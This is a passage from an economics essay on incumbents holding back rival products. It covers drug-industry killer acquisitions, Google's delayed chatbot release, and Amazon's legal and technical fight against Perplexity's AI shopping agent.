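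Doctors in Europe and Canada treated the same conditions with Synacthen Depot, a synthetic version that cost a fraction as much. In June 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen from Novartis. The FTC later charged that it did so to protect Acthar's monopoly. According to a summary of the complaint by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, three other companies had studied the drug, made formal offers, and planned to launch it in the United States. Questcor outbid them with a guaranteed $135 million, in a deal that could have reached $300 million. It had only "inchoate plans" for the drug, according to the complaint as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Mallinckrodt Pays $100 Million in One of FTC's Last Antitrust Actions* (2017).

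The guaranteed payment was a small price for protecting Acthar. According to BioWorld, Acthar's 2015 sales were $1.037 billion, 36 percent more than in the last full year before another drug company, Mallinckrodt, bought Questcor. Sales in that earlier year were therefore about $760 million, and the payment equaled about nine weeks of that year's sales.

In January 2017 Mallinckrodt agreed to pay $100 million, equal to about 35 days of Acthar sales, and to license Synacthen to a competitor. Marathon Pharmaceuticals received the license, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Mallinckrodt Pays $100M to Settle Price Gouging Suit* (2017). Because of the settlement, the allegations never went to trial. A Mallinckrodt spokesperson quoted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter* strongly disagreed with them.

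The best evidence against Questcor is that the losing bidders, who had no Acthar sales to protect, wanted to finish developing Synacthen. Assuming one of them would have started work immediately, the purchase delayed American development by about three and a half years. The delay to patients is harder to estimate because Synacthen still needed regulatory approval.

### Why the owner of the old drug can pay more

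*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) explains how a firm that will abandon a project can outbid firms that would complete it. In the paper's model, a small firm has one unfinished drug, and an established firm with a similar product can buy it. The drug's owner then decides whether to pay for the rest of its development, which may fail.

Suppose the established firm earns 100 from its existing drug. If the small firm launches the new drug, the small firm earns 50 and the established firm's profit falls to 40. If the established firm owns both drugs, it earns 120. Finishing the new drug costs 15, and the chance of success is one half.

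For the small firm, development is worth 10, which is half of 50 (25) minus the cost of 15. The established firm would gain only 20 from a success, because the new drug would take sales from its old one (the replacement effect). Half of 20 is less than the cost of 15, so the established firm would end the project.

The incumbent would still pay more for the project than anyone else. If it doesn't buy, there is a 50% chance that its profit will fall from 100 to 40, an expected loss of 30. It can therefore bid up to 30 for a project worth 10 to the small firm, or to an outside buyer who would finish it. Both firms can gain from the sale, while patients lose a possible new drug and the lower prices that competition would bring.

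A buyer has less incentive to end a rival project if several companies already sell similar drugs, because the new drug would take only some of its sales from the buyer. The incentive is also weaker if the patent on the buyer's drug is about to expire, since generic copies will soon take most of that drug's profit anyway. A buyer that is much better at developing drugs than the small firm it bought may find the project worth finishing.

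### What happened to 16,000 projects

To test the model, Cunningham and colleagues used a commercial database that follows drug projects even when they change owners. It held 35,712 projects begun between 1989 and 2010. The main analysis covers the 16,015 with recorded activity after they began, and the results were consistent in the wider group.

Other companies acquired the firms behind 22 percent of the 16,015 projects. In the study, an acquired project counts as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. For example, two blood pressure drugs that both block calcium channels would overlap. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own drugs or projects.

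Companies seldom announce that they have ended a project, so the study checks whether each project had any recorded development activity in a given year, such as a new clinical trial or patent application. Because any takeover can disrupt research, it compares acquired projects that overlap with the buyer's products to acquired projects that don't.

Before the acquisitions, overlapping and non-overlapping projects had similar rates of activity. Afterward, the yearly chance of activity was about 17.5 percent for projects that did not overlap and 13.4 percent for those that did, a gap of 4.1 percentage points, or 23.4 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be as small as 0.4 points or as large as 7.8.

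The pattern fits the model. Overlap reduced the yearly chance of activity by 6.5 percentage points where no more than about two similar drugs were on the market, but made no clear difference in more crowded markets. The drop was also concentrated among buyers whose own patents had more than five years left, although that result comes from a small sample and depends on how the analysis adjusts for project age.

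Cunningham and colleagues estimated how many acquisitions were killer acquisitions by assuming that some buyers in overlapping deals always end the project, while the rest develop projects at the normal 17.5 percent rate. For the average development rate in overlapping deals to fall to 13.4 percent, 23.4 percent of those deals would have to be killer acquisitions. Overlapping deals are 22.7 percent of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions would be 5.3 percent of the total. The estimate rises to 7.4 percent if the normal rate is taken to be 19.9 percent, the rate for projects that nobody acquired.

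They call these estimates conservative because some killed projects may continue for a while before they end. But the calculation attributes the entire gap to killing, so the estimates are too high if part of the gap has another cause.

The study's count of 46 to 63 killer acquisitions a year is less reliable than its percentages. It counts acquired projects, so buying a firm with several drugs can add more than one to the total. It is also based on the assumption that companies acquire just over half of all projects, compared with 22 percent in the main sample. At 22 percent, the count would be 19 to 27 a year.

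### Deals just below the reporting threshold

American companies must report large acquisitions to antitrust agencies before completing them. The reporting threshold for most drug deals was $200 million in 2000, and the government adjusts it each year. Acquisitions of overlapping projects cluster just below the threshold, while other drug acquisitions do not.

The study also covered all projects, overlapping or not, that companies bought in deals within 5 percent of the threshold. Of those just below it, 1.8 percent reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent of those just above. These percentages would fit one launch among 56 drugs below the threshold and six among 66 above it, so very few drugs may account for the difference. There was no such difference around an invented threshold of $150 million.

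The clustering is better evidence that buyers wanted to avoid scrutiny. A company might also keep a harmless deal small to save the time and expense of a review. But if that explained the clustering, deals without an overlap should cluster too, unless their buyers expect an easier review.

### Other reasons to end a project

The yearly chance of activity fell by 12.1 percentage points even when the acquired firm had only one drug, so the result doesn't seem to come from buyers acquiring several drugs and keeping only the best. Buyers could still have been choosing between the acquired drug and a similar one of their own, and sensibly dropping the weaker. But that explanation fits poorly with the crowded markets, where buyers would have had the same reason to drop a duplicate but overlap made no clear difference.

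The evidence suggests that buyers ended overlapping projects immediately rather than postponing them. Overlapping projects were 20.9 percent more likely to have no further activity after the acquisition. When Cunningham and colleagues removed every project with no activity after the acquisition, the gap between overlapping and other projects vanished.

Buyers in the drug data did not seem to want the acquired firms' staff, which is sometimes why technology companies buy a start-up and drop its product. Only 22 percent of the acquired firms' inventors went to work for the buyer. Those who did averaged 3.2 patents over the next five years, down from 4.6 in the five years before, a larger drop than among inventors who went elsewhere. Buyers did not seem to want the technology either. Their later drugs were no more chemically similar to the acquired ones than their earlier drugs had been, and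 the buyers were no more likely to cite the acquired projects' patents.

The projects do not appear to have been failing already when the buyers acquired them. Activity on them had not slowed beforehand, and buyers paid about as much for firms whose projects overlapped with their own as for other firms.

### Later studies and who paid for them

Cunningham and colleagues are academics. They had support from Yale University centers for access to data, and they received a policy award from Portugal's competition authority. The two main later studies come from economic consultancies.

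The European Commission, which reviews large mergers, commissioned the consultancy Lear to study drug industry deals. The resulting study, *Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), covers deals from 2014 to 2018, including licenses and research agreements as well as takeovers. Enough information was available on 3,193 deals, of which 240 brought together closely competing drugs. In 183 of those, work on at least one of the competing drugs later stopped.

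That number alone is weak evidence, because most drug projects stop eventually. The researchers set aside cases with an apparent technical reason, such as trouble recruiting patients, and checked about half of the remaining deals by hand. This left 89 of the 240 deals, or 37 percent, that deserved further scrutiny. About three a year were mergers or acquisitions.

These 89 deals are only suspected cases. The researchers usually could not tell from public records whether a company had dropped a drug to protect another product, and they had no access to internal documents. Freshfields, a corporate law firm, accurately summarizes the study as offering "no conclusive evidence," but the study did not rule out this motive either. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that competition agencies should remain concerned about killer acquisitions. They also cite an earlier study for the Commission, which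 found that projects were more likely to stop when they overlapped with the buyer's own.

The other consultancy study, by Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues at Cornerstone Research, makes acquisitions look beneficial. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (2025) followed 33,099 projects begun between 1995 and 2024 and found that 7.7 percent of acquired projects reached the American market, compared with 3.9 percent of the rest. Small firms' projects reached the market more often when the buyer had already launched a drug (9.2 percent) than when it had not (3.3 percent). Al-Chanati and colleagues suggest that experienced buyers supply money and expertise that small firms lack.

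Part of this advantage is probably due to selection, because a project has to survive long enough for someone to buy it, and buyers prefer promising ones. Comparing experienced with inexperienced buyers is more informative, and experienced buyers still did better among projects acquired within three years of starting.

But the study does not separate overlapping acquisitions from others, so it cannot test for killer acquisitions. Both findings can be true, because even if 5 to 7 percent of acquisitions end a project to protect an old drug, the rest could still raise the average launch rate.

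### Unfinished projects

The AT&T and Kodak cases are famous because people suspected the companies of suppressing a product. These cases therefore cannot show how often companies do this. The drug study covers thousands of projects, whether or not anyone suspected the buyer, so it can be used to estimate a base rate. However, its estimate of 5.3 to 7.4 percent covers only acquired projects, and companies can also hold back drugs they invented themselves.

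Nearly all of these projects were also years of trials away from being technically ready, and most would have failed. If 19 to 63 projects are killed each year, and they would otherwise have reached the market at the rates Al-Chanati and colleagues found, 3.9 to 7.7 percent, patients would lose about one to five drugs a year. The loss could be somewhat larger, because some recent projects counted as not launched may still succeed.

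The base rate may not apply to finished products. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a buyer ends a project only because completing it would cost more than the buyer expects to gain. If there were no completion costs left to pay, the established firm in the example would sell both drugs and earn 120 instead of 100. A company would withhold a finished product only if selling it alongside the old one reduced total profit. The waiting model assumes that it does, but Cunningham and colleagues' model rules this out.

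Synacthen falls between the two. Doctors abroad were already using it, but Questcor would have had to pay to get a competitor to Acthar approved in the United States.

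## Google and the chatbots it built before ChatGPT

Google's researchers described a working chatbot in January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The evidence suggests that Google could have released an entertaining but unreliable chatbot about a year before ChatGPT. It held back mainly because it feared what the chatbot might say. People often accuse Google of holding the technology back to protect its search advertising, which earned most of its money and which a chatbot could undermine, but this was probably a smaller reason.

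### From the transformer to Bard

In 2017 Google researchers published a paper on the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Publishing the design let anyone build on it, as OpenAI did, so Google is unlikely to have been trying to suppress a threat to its search engine at the time.

Around 2018 a Google engineer named Daniel De Freitas started building a chatbot as a side project. It became Meena, which Google described in a paper in January 2020. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, then joined the project. The team enlarged the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app that limited them to a few set activities.

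| Date | Event | Time from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer paper | 65 months before |
| January 2020 | Meena paper | 34 months before |
| May 2021 | LaMDA demonstration | 18 months before |
| August 2022 | Small public tests of LaMDA | 3 months before |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
| February 2023 | Google announces its own chatbot, Bard | 2 months after |

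### Whether Meena and LaMDA were ready

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had people chat with Meena about anything they liked and judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79 percent on the two measures, compared with 86 percent for humans and 56 percent for the best of the other chatbots tested. A program that answered only "I don't know" or "ok" would score 35 percent.

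These scores are impressive, but neither measures whether a reply was true or harmful. The testers also had no incentive to provoke the chatbot, whereas members of the public certainly would try to. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) measured the model's safety and accuracy. Their accuracy measure, groundedness, was the share of replies with factual claims in which an authoritative source could support those claims. Making the model larger improved its conversation but did much less for safety and groundedness. Training it on human ratings and letting it look things up improved both, but LaMDA still fell short of human levels. According to the Wall Street Journal, people who used tools built on LaMDA's technology said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did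 not exist.

Cost is harder to assess, because Google did not publish what either chatbot cost to run. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), about 50 times as many as Meena, so each word it produced would have taken roughly 50 times as much computation. But OpenAI's GPT-3 was larger, at 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI had been selling access to it since 2020, so a model of LaMDA's size was affordable for at least some uses.

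Answering every search with a chatbot might have been too expensive for Google. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, puts Google's traffic at 8.5 billion searches a day. If each AI answer had cost one cent, answering all of them would have cost $31 billion a year, almost a fifth of Google's 2022 search revenue.

LaMDA's readiness depended on the product. A chatbot that speaks as the dwarf planet Pluto can make things up without doing much harm, and by 2021 LaMDA was probably good enough for that. It was not yet ready to be a source of facts, especially in a search engine that people consult about medicine doses.

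### How a search earns money

Advertisers bid to have their ads appear beside the results for particular searches, and they generally pay only when someone clicks. Google's search revenue is therefore roughly

searches × ad clicks per search × price per click.

Suppose 1,000 searches produce 50 ad clicks at $1 each, for $50 in revenue. That is 5 cents a search, close to the average obtained by dividing Google's 2022 revenue by Kahn's traffic figure. If direct answers satisfy some of those users and clicks fall to 30, revenue falls to $30. To recover the loss, Google would need two-thirds more searches or a price of $1.67 per click.

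A single answer also leaves less room for ads than a page of links. In a New York Times article from December 2022, Grant and Metz quoted Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a start-up building similar technology. He said that if Google answered every query perfectly, "you won't click on any ads."

He overstated the problem. Many searches, such as those for a historical date, attract few advertisers. Someone who wants to buy running shoes still has to visit a shop's website, even after reading a perfect answer about them. Google had also shown short direct answers above some results before ChatGPT without giving up its advertising business. But there was a real risk to its search business, which brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60 percent of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

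### What people at Google said

The most detailed account of Google's decisions is a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to add it to Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. Executives turned them down several times. In late 2021 the pair left to start their own company, although Pichai had personally asked them to stay.

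Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's Meena chatbot until 2020, told the Journal that the company's leaders rejected even a limited release, saying the chatbot did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. Nemade spoke under his own name about a project he knew well, but he left before the later decisions about LaMDA.

The evidence that advertising was a motive comes from current and former employees whom the Journal did not name. They said years of controversy had made executives wary of what a public demonstration could do to Google's reputation and its search advertising business. In one of those controversies, Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but decided against it after his claims caused arguments inside the company. If he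 is right, Google was close to a release six months before ChatGPT, even though it had just as much advertising to protect then.

Shazeer said in a video interview posted in January 2023 that the chatbot had "caused a bit of a stir inside of Google." He and De Freitas decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup." These remarks are equally consistent with Google being worried about its reputation, slow, or self-protective.

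Google cofounder Sergey Brin was blunter in a talk at Stanford in December 2025. In the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he says that Google "messed up" by underinvesting in the transformer and not taking it seriously enough, and that it was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things." His admission is credible because it is embarrassing. But he had stepped back from daily management in 2019, so he may have known about the decisions on Meena and LaMDA only secondhand. As a founder, he also has good reason to blame the delay on timidity rather than on protecting a monopoly.

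Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Google Assistant before leading the Bard product team, told Kahn that unreliable answers kept LaMDA out of Assistant. None of these named sources gave advertising as the main reason.

### Safety, reputation and advertising

Google's refusals are better evidence of its motives than its explanations are. It refused a small release of Meena to researchers, which would have replaced almost no searches. If it had mainly wanted to protect search ads, it would have had little reason to refuse. Google also held LaMDA back from Assistant, where a better chatbot would have put less advertising at risk because Assistant already gave people a single spoken answer, with little room for ads. 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* argues that Assistant was a better place for LaMDA than search, partly because people expect less accuracy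 from it.

Fear of what the chatbot might say explains these refusals better, but Google could have feared harm to users or harm to itself. The two are hard to separate because the same offensive or false reply causes both. OpenAI, which had no search business, also hesitated on safety grounds, initially withholding its GPT-2 model from the public over possible misuse. But OpenAI let researchers use a version of GPT-2, and Google refused that kind of release for Meena, so Google's extra caution was probably about its reputation.

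Google did have more to lose from an error than a small company would. When it announced Bard in February 2023, a promotional screenshot included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value within 48 hours of journalists reporting the mistake, though some investors may have been reacting to a broader fear that Google had fallen behind.

This kind of caution also comes from having an existing business, but it is different from a fear of cannibalization. A chatbot that embarrasses Google could damage trust in its search engine even if nobody uses the chatbot instead of searching. The unnamed employees' remark about search advertising could refer to either danger.

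Google's advertising profits may also have slowed it down indirectly. Praveen Seshadri, who joined Google when it bought his start-up, wrote after leaving that a "money-printing machine called 'Ads'" had hidden the company's other faults. Other former employees described red tape and a demand that any new product have an enormous impact. Lucas and Goh's account of Kodak's middle managers is similar. Brin's point about underinvestment may also belong here. It suggests that a good chatbot might have been ready sooner with more computing power, though he did not say that Google underinvested to protect search.

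### OpenAI and Character as comparisons

OpenAI had no search revenue to protect, but it did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, about four months later. Under the comparison-firm test, with OpenAI as the comparison, Google's search business can explain at most those four months of delay, and Google must have spent some of that time building the product.

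The test probably understates the delay, because OpenAI may not have been able to build the same product any earlier. The Journal describes the technology behind Google's chatbot as more powerful than anything else available in about 2020. OpenAI improved ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kind of replies that people rate highest. If OpenAI was still working out how to make a good chatbot in 2021, the date it launched ChatGPT is weak evidence of when Google could have launched one.

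De Freitas and Shazeer's start-up, Character, is a better comparison in this respect. They incorporated it in November 2021 and in 2022 released a product that let people talk to imitations of Socrates and other characters. The engineers who had built LaMDA therefore needed at most about 13 months to start again and release a product. Google already had LaMDA and could presumably have released something similar in 2021 or early 2022, at most 18 months before ChatGPT and more likely about a year before. Character's role-playing software did not have to be accurate, so its release is not evidence of when a dependable source of answers could have launched.

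Google was also slow with products that posed little threat to its ads. OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, but Google did not preview its own generative AI service for cloud customers until March 2023. Such a service would have brought in new revenue without replacing many searches, so the lag suggests caution, underinvestment or slow management.

### After ChatGPT

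ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved employees from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to work on AI products. Pichai later denied issuing a code red but said he had asked teams to move urgently. Brin and his cofounder, Larry Page, became more involved again. Google announced Bard the day before a Microsoft event about adding OpenAI's technology to the Bing search engine.

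Google also became more willing to release an imperfect product. It told the Journal that it wanted testers to have Bard, even if the chatbot had flaws, because there was so much excitement about the technology. Some contract workers who rated Bard's answers said they had as little as five minutes to check replies on complex subjects, though Google said their ratings were one of many sources of data. In July 2023 Krawczyk acknowledged that Bard still invented facts, which he said was why Google had launched it "as an experiment."

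Google launched Bard without solving the accuracy problem, so it had not been waiting for a solution. In the waiting model, an incumbent that had been protecting its ad profits would also have launched after a rival did, because holding back would no longer keep those profits undisturbed. But a company worried about its reputation would have followed OpenAI too, because ChatGPT had shown that millions of people would accept a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, and Google's mistakes would no longer be the only ones in the news. Krawczyk says his team had been waiting for a signal that users were ready and began to see such signals in the fall of 2022.

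In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In his September 2025 decision on remedies, he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He considered AI companies better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except possibly Microsoft. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but prohibited exclusive distribution deals, including deals for its Gemini chatbot. For years before ChatGPT, then, Google had faced little pressure in search, so it risked little by waiting to release its chatbots, whatever its reason.

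### What AI answers did to search revenue

Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary results in the United States in May 2024. A year later it opened AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot, to all American users.

Search revenue has kept growing. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and PPC Land's coverage of the second quarter give figures from Alphabet's quarterly reports. The 2025 amount below is calculated from the growth rate Xinhua reports.

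| Quarter | Search revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | About $56.6 billion | 14.5% |
| April–June 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| July–September 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

At the latest rate, search would earn $253 billion a year, almost 60 percent more than in 2022. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports from Alphabet's filing that users clicked on 8 percent more ads than a year earlier and that advertisers paid 4 percent more per click, which together account for the 12 percent rise. Pichai also said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. If searches grew by more than 8 percent, each one produced fewer ad clicks on average, as the critics had predicted, but total clicks still rose because people searched more.

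AI Mode has brought some of the feared loss. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, blamed the slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 on "lower monetization" in AI Mode, according to a Register article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). He added that people would not otherwise have made most of their AI Mode searches. Searches that replace nothing cannot reduce revenue, so Schindler's explanation suggests that some AI Mode searches replace more profitable ones. AI Mode could still add to revenue overall. For example, if an ordinary search earns 5 cents and half of AI Mode searches replace one, revenue rises as long as each AI Mode search earns more than 2.5 cents.

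The loss so far appears small. If search revenue had kept growing at 17 percent, Google would have earned about $2.8 billion more in the third quarter, or 4 percent of its search revenue. The loss from AI Mode would be smaller still if other factors contributed to the slowdown.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent the day after the news, their largest one-day drop since trading began in 2004. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) attributes the fall partly to concern about spending on AI, so the drop does not measure the damage to search advertising alone.

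Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, reports that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. Search's share fell because Google's cloud computing business doubled in size. Excluding cloud computing, search made up about 65 percent of Alphabet's revenue in both years. Landymore also describes a marketer who cut one client's monthly spending on search ads from $2,000 to $500, and Google may be losing revenue this way from some kinds of advertiser.

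Google has not retreated from AI Mode, despite its lower earnings. Reports that Google was testing the removal of the AI Mode button trace back to one user's screenshot, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). In the same week, Google extended AI Mode's ads to ten more countries.

Any worry Google's executives had about advertising in 2021 may still have been reasonable, despite these results. Google has since had several years to learn how to place ads around AI answers, and nobody knows what search would have earned without chatbots. Like AT&T's managers, the executives could only act on the profits they expected.

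Defending search may later have delayed Google's work on agentic coding, in which an AI system carries out programming tasks largely on its own. A DeepMind employee quoted in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* said in July 2026 that Google had neglected agentic coding while it raced to protect search from ChatGPT. This is one unnamed employee's opinion, but it is plausible because assigning engineers to defend an existing product leaves fewer to build others.

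## Amazon and AI shopping agents, 2025 and 2026

Amazon faces AI agents that other companies have built and that can shop in its store without its help, whereas Google could decide when to release its own chatbots. Amazon has tried to keep the agents out with requests, a lawsuit and technical blocks. A federal appeals court rejected its main legal argument in August 2026, but Amazon blocked another company's agent the next month. The closest precedent is the blocking of internet calls by companies that controlled access and also sold the service those calls threatened.

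### What a shopping agent does

A shopping agent is AI software that buys products for its user. If a user asks for running shoes under $100, the agent searches a store, compares the results, and can pay through the user's account.

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released such an agent in 2025 as an optional Assistant inside its web browser, Comet. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's screen and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store. Comet itself runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon as any other browser would. The court based its decision on this arrangement.

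### What Amazon could lose

Sellers pay Amazon to show their products prominently to shoppers. Amazon's advertising revenue was $68 billion in 2025, around 10 percent of its total revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Ads could still influence purchases made through agents, because an agent might choose a sponsored product and some users will look over its choice before paying. SiliconANGLE's (2025) claim that targeted advertising no longer works without human eyes on the products therefore goes too far. But if a tenth of Amazon's advertising revenue depended on shoppers who switched to agents, and ads earned nothing from agents, Amazon would lose $6.8 billion a year.

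Amazon would also lose some control over what it recommends. It complained to Business Insider that agents bypass the personalization in its shopping pages and show people products without considering their shopping history (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

Amazon has its own AI shopping tools. The main difference between one of them, Help Me Decide, and Perplexity's agent is that Help Me Decide needs a person looking at the website. Amazon also had Rufus, which summarized reviews and suggested purchases when a shopper clicked its icon. In May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which answers some searches with AI-written comparisons or suggestions. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that Alexa for Shopping appears in the search bar by default. Amazon is therefore deploying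 the technology quickly in a form that keeps shoppers on its own pages.

Whether Amazon profits from blocking outside shopping agents depends on how many of the agents' users still order from Amazon. Suppose an order earns Amazon $3 from the sale and $5 from ads the shopper sees. An order placed by an agent earns only the $3. If Amazon blocks the agent, it earns $8 from a user who places the order personally and nothing from one who shops elsewhere. Blocking is then more profitable if more than three in eight users order from Amazon themselves.

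A store whose customers would readily leave should admit the agent instead. If only one in four stayed, the store would earn an average of $2 per user by blocking the agent, compared with $3 by admitting it. The same agent can therefore threaten the largest store while bringing new customers to its competitors. This calculation leaves out customers who leave for good and any fee the store could charge the agent's maker.

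### The suit against Perplexity

In late 2024, Amazon reportedly first asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents in Amazon's store. According to SiliconANGLE, Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. By then, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store.

Their main disagreement was over the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the Assistant was active, which would also have let Amazon block it. Perplexity refused. Amazon identified and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string to get around the block.

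During the same months, Amazon was trying to keep out software that collects information from its pages. In August 2025 it added six AI-related crawlers, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, to its robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers a website doesn't want, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). That November it added the crawler ChatGPT uses to look up live information for its users. People ask ChatGPT around 50 million shopping questions a day, according to an OpenAI working paper cited by Modern Retail (2025). However, a robots.txt file has no legal force and crawlers can ignore it, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes.

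Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone. Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would keep the Assistant out until the case was decided. District judge Maxine Chesney indicated at a hearing that the decision was a close call, then granted the injunction on March 9, 2026.

The injunction had little practical effect, as it was probably in force for a few days at most. Chesney postponed it for seven days, Perplexity appealed the next day, and the appeals court then suspended the injunction until it could hear the case. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) nevertheless describes the injunction as having kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts.

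Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, canceled the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. According to Constantin, the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

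### Who is accessing the store

Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without authorization. Perplexity's users had given the Assistant permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had refused permission. Chesney held that the users' permission was not enough. The appeals court concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not decide whose permission counts.

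Amazon argued that Perplexity was the visitor because its servers directed the Assistant's actions. It pointed out that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper." Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without making Apple the visitor.

Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, read "whoever" in the federal law as referring to a person, so the Assistant, as a tool, could not break the law. The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. In 2021, the Supreme Court had interpreted "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it, but never contacted Amazon's servers directly. Smith concluded that the user,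 rather than Perplexity, had entered Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help.

He also relied on the rule that courts should interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. Under Amazon's interpretation, ordinary shoppers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity enter the site.

Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case in which the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that combined people's contacts from several social networks. Power had kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under that ruling, a platform can withdraw a company's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords. Smith replied that the court had assumed in 2016 that Power accessed Facebook, without examining whether it did.

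Smith limited his decision to the evidence in this case and left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. The amended complaint could therefore matter a great deal if Amazon shows that Perplexity's servers did more than the court believed. Smith also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

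### Amazon's reasons

Amazon says its objections are about security, privacy and the quality of shopping. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, but the court was reviewing a preliminary order and there has been no trial.

Amazon said that several researchers had confirmed the security risks of using Perplexity's software. Perplexity replied that it had since addressed the risks and that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon. Smith accepted that the declaration gave some support to the idea that the Assistant could create security risks for Amazon.

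The privacy concern has more merit. Chesney found strong evidence that the Assistant sends private information from users' accounts to Perplexity's servers. Users choose to turn the Assistant on, but some may not realize that it sends pictures of their account pages off their computers.

Amazon's witnesses said that the Assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations." That is plausible for a new product, but the customer is harmed most by a poor choice and can stop using the agent. Smith also questioned how much Amazon's reputation would suffer, since customers who chose to use the Assistant might blame it for a bad purchase.

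Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable in principle. A store that cannot tell an agent from a person will find it harder to investigate disputed orders or detect fraud. But Perplexity had good reason to expect Amazon to use the identification to block its agent, because Amazon had already told it to stay out.

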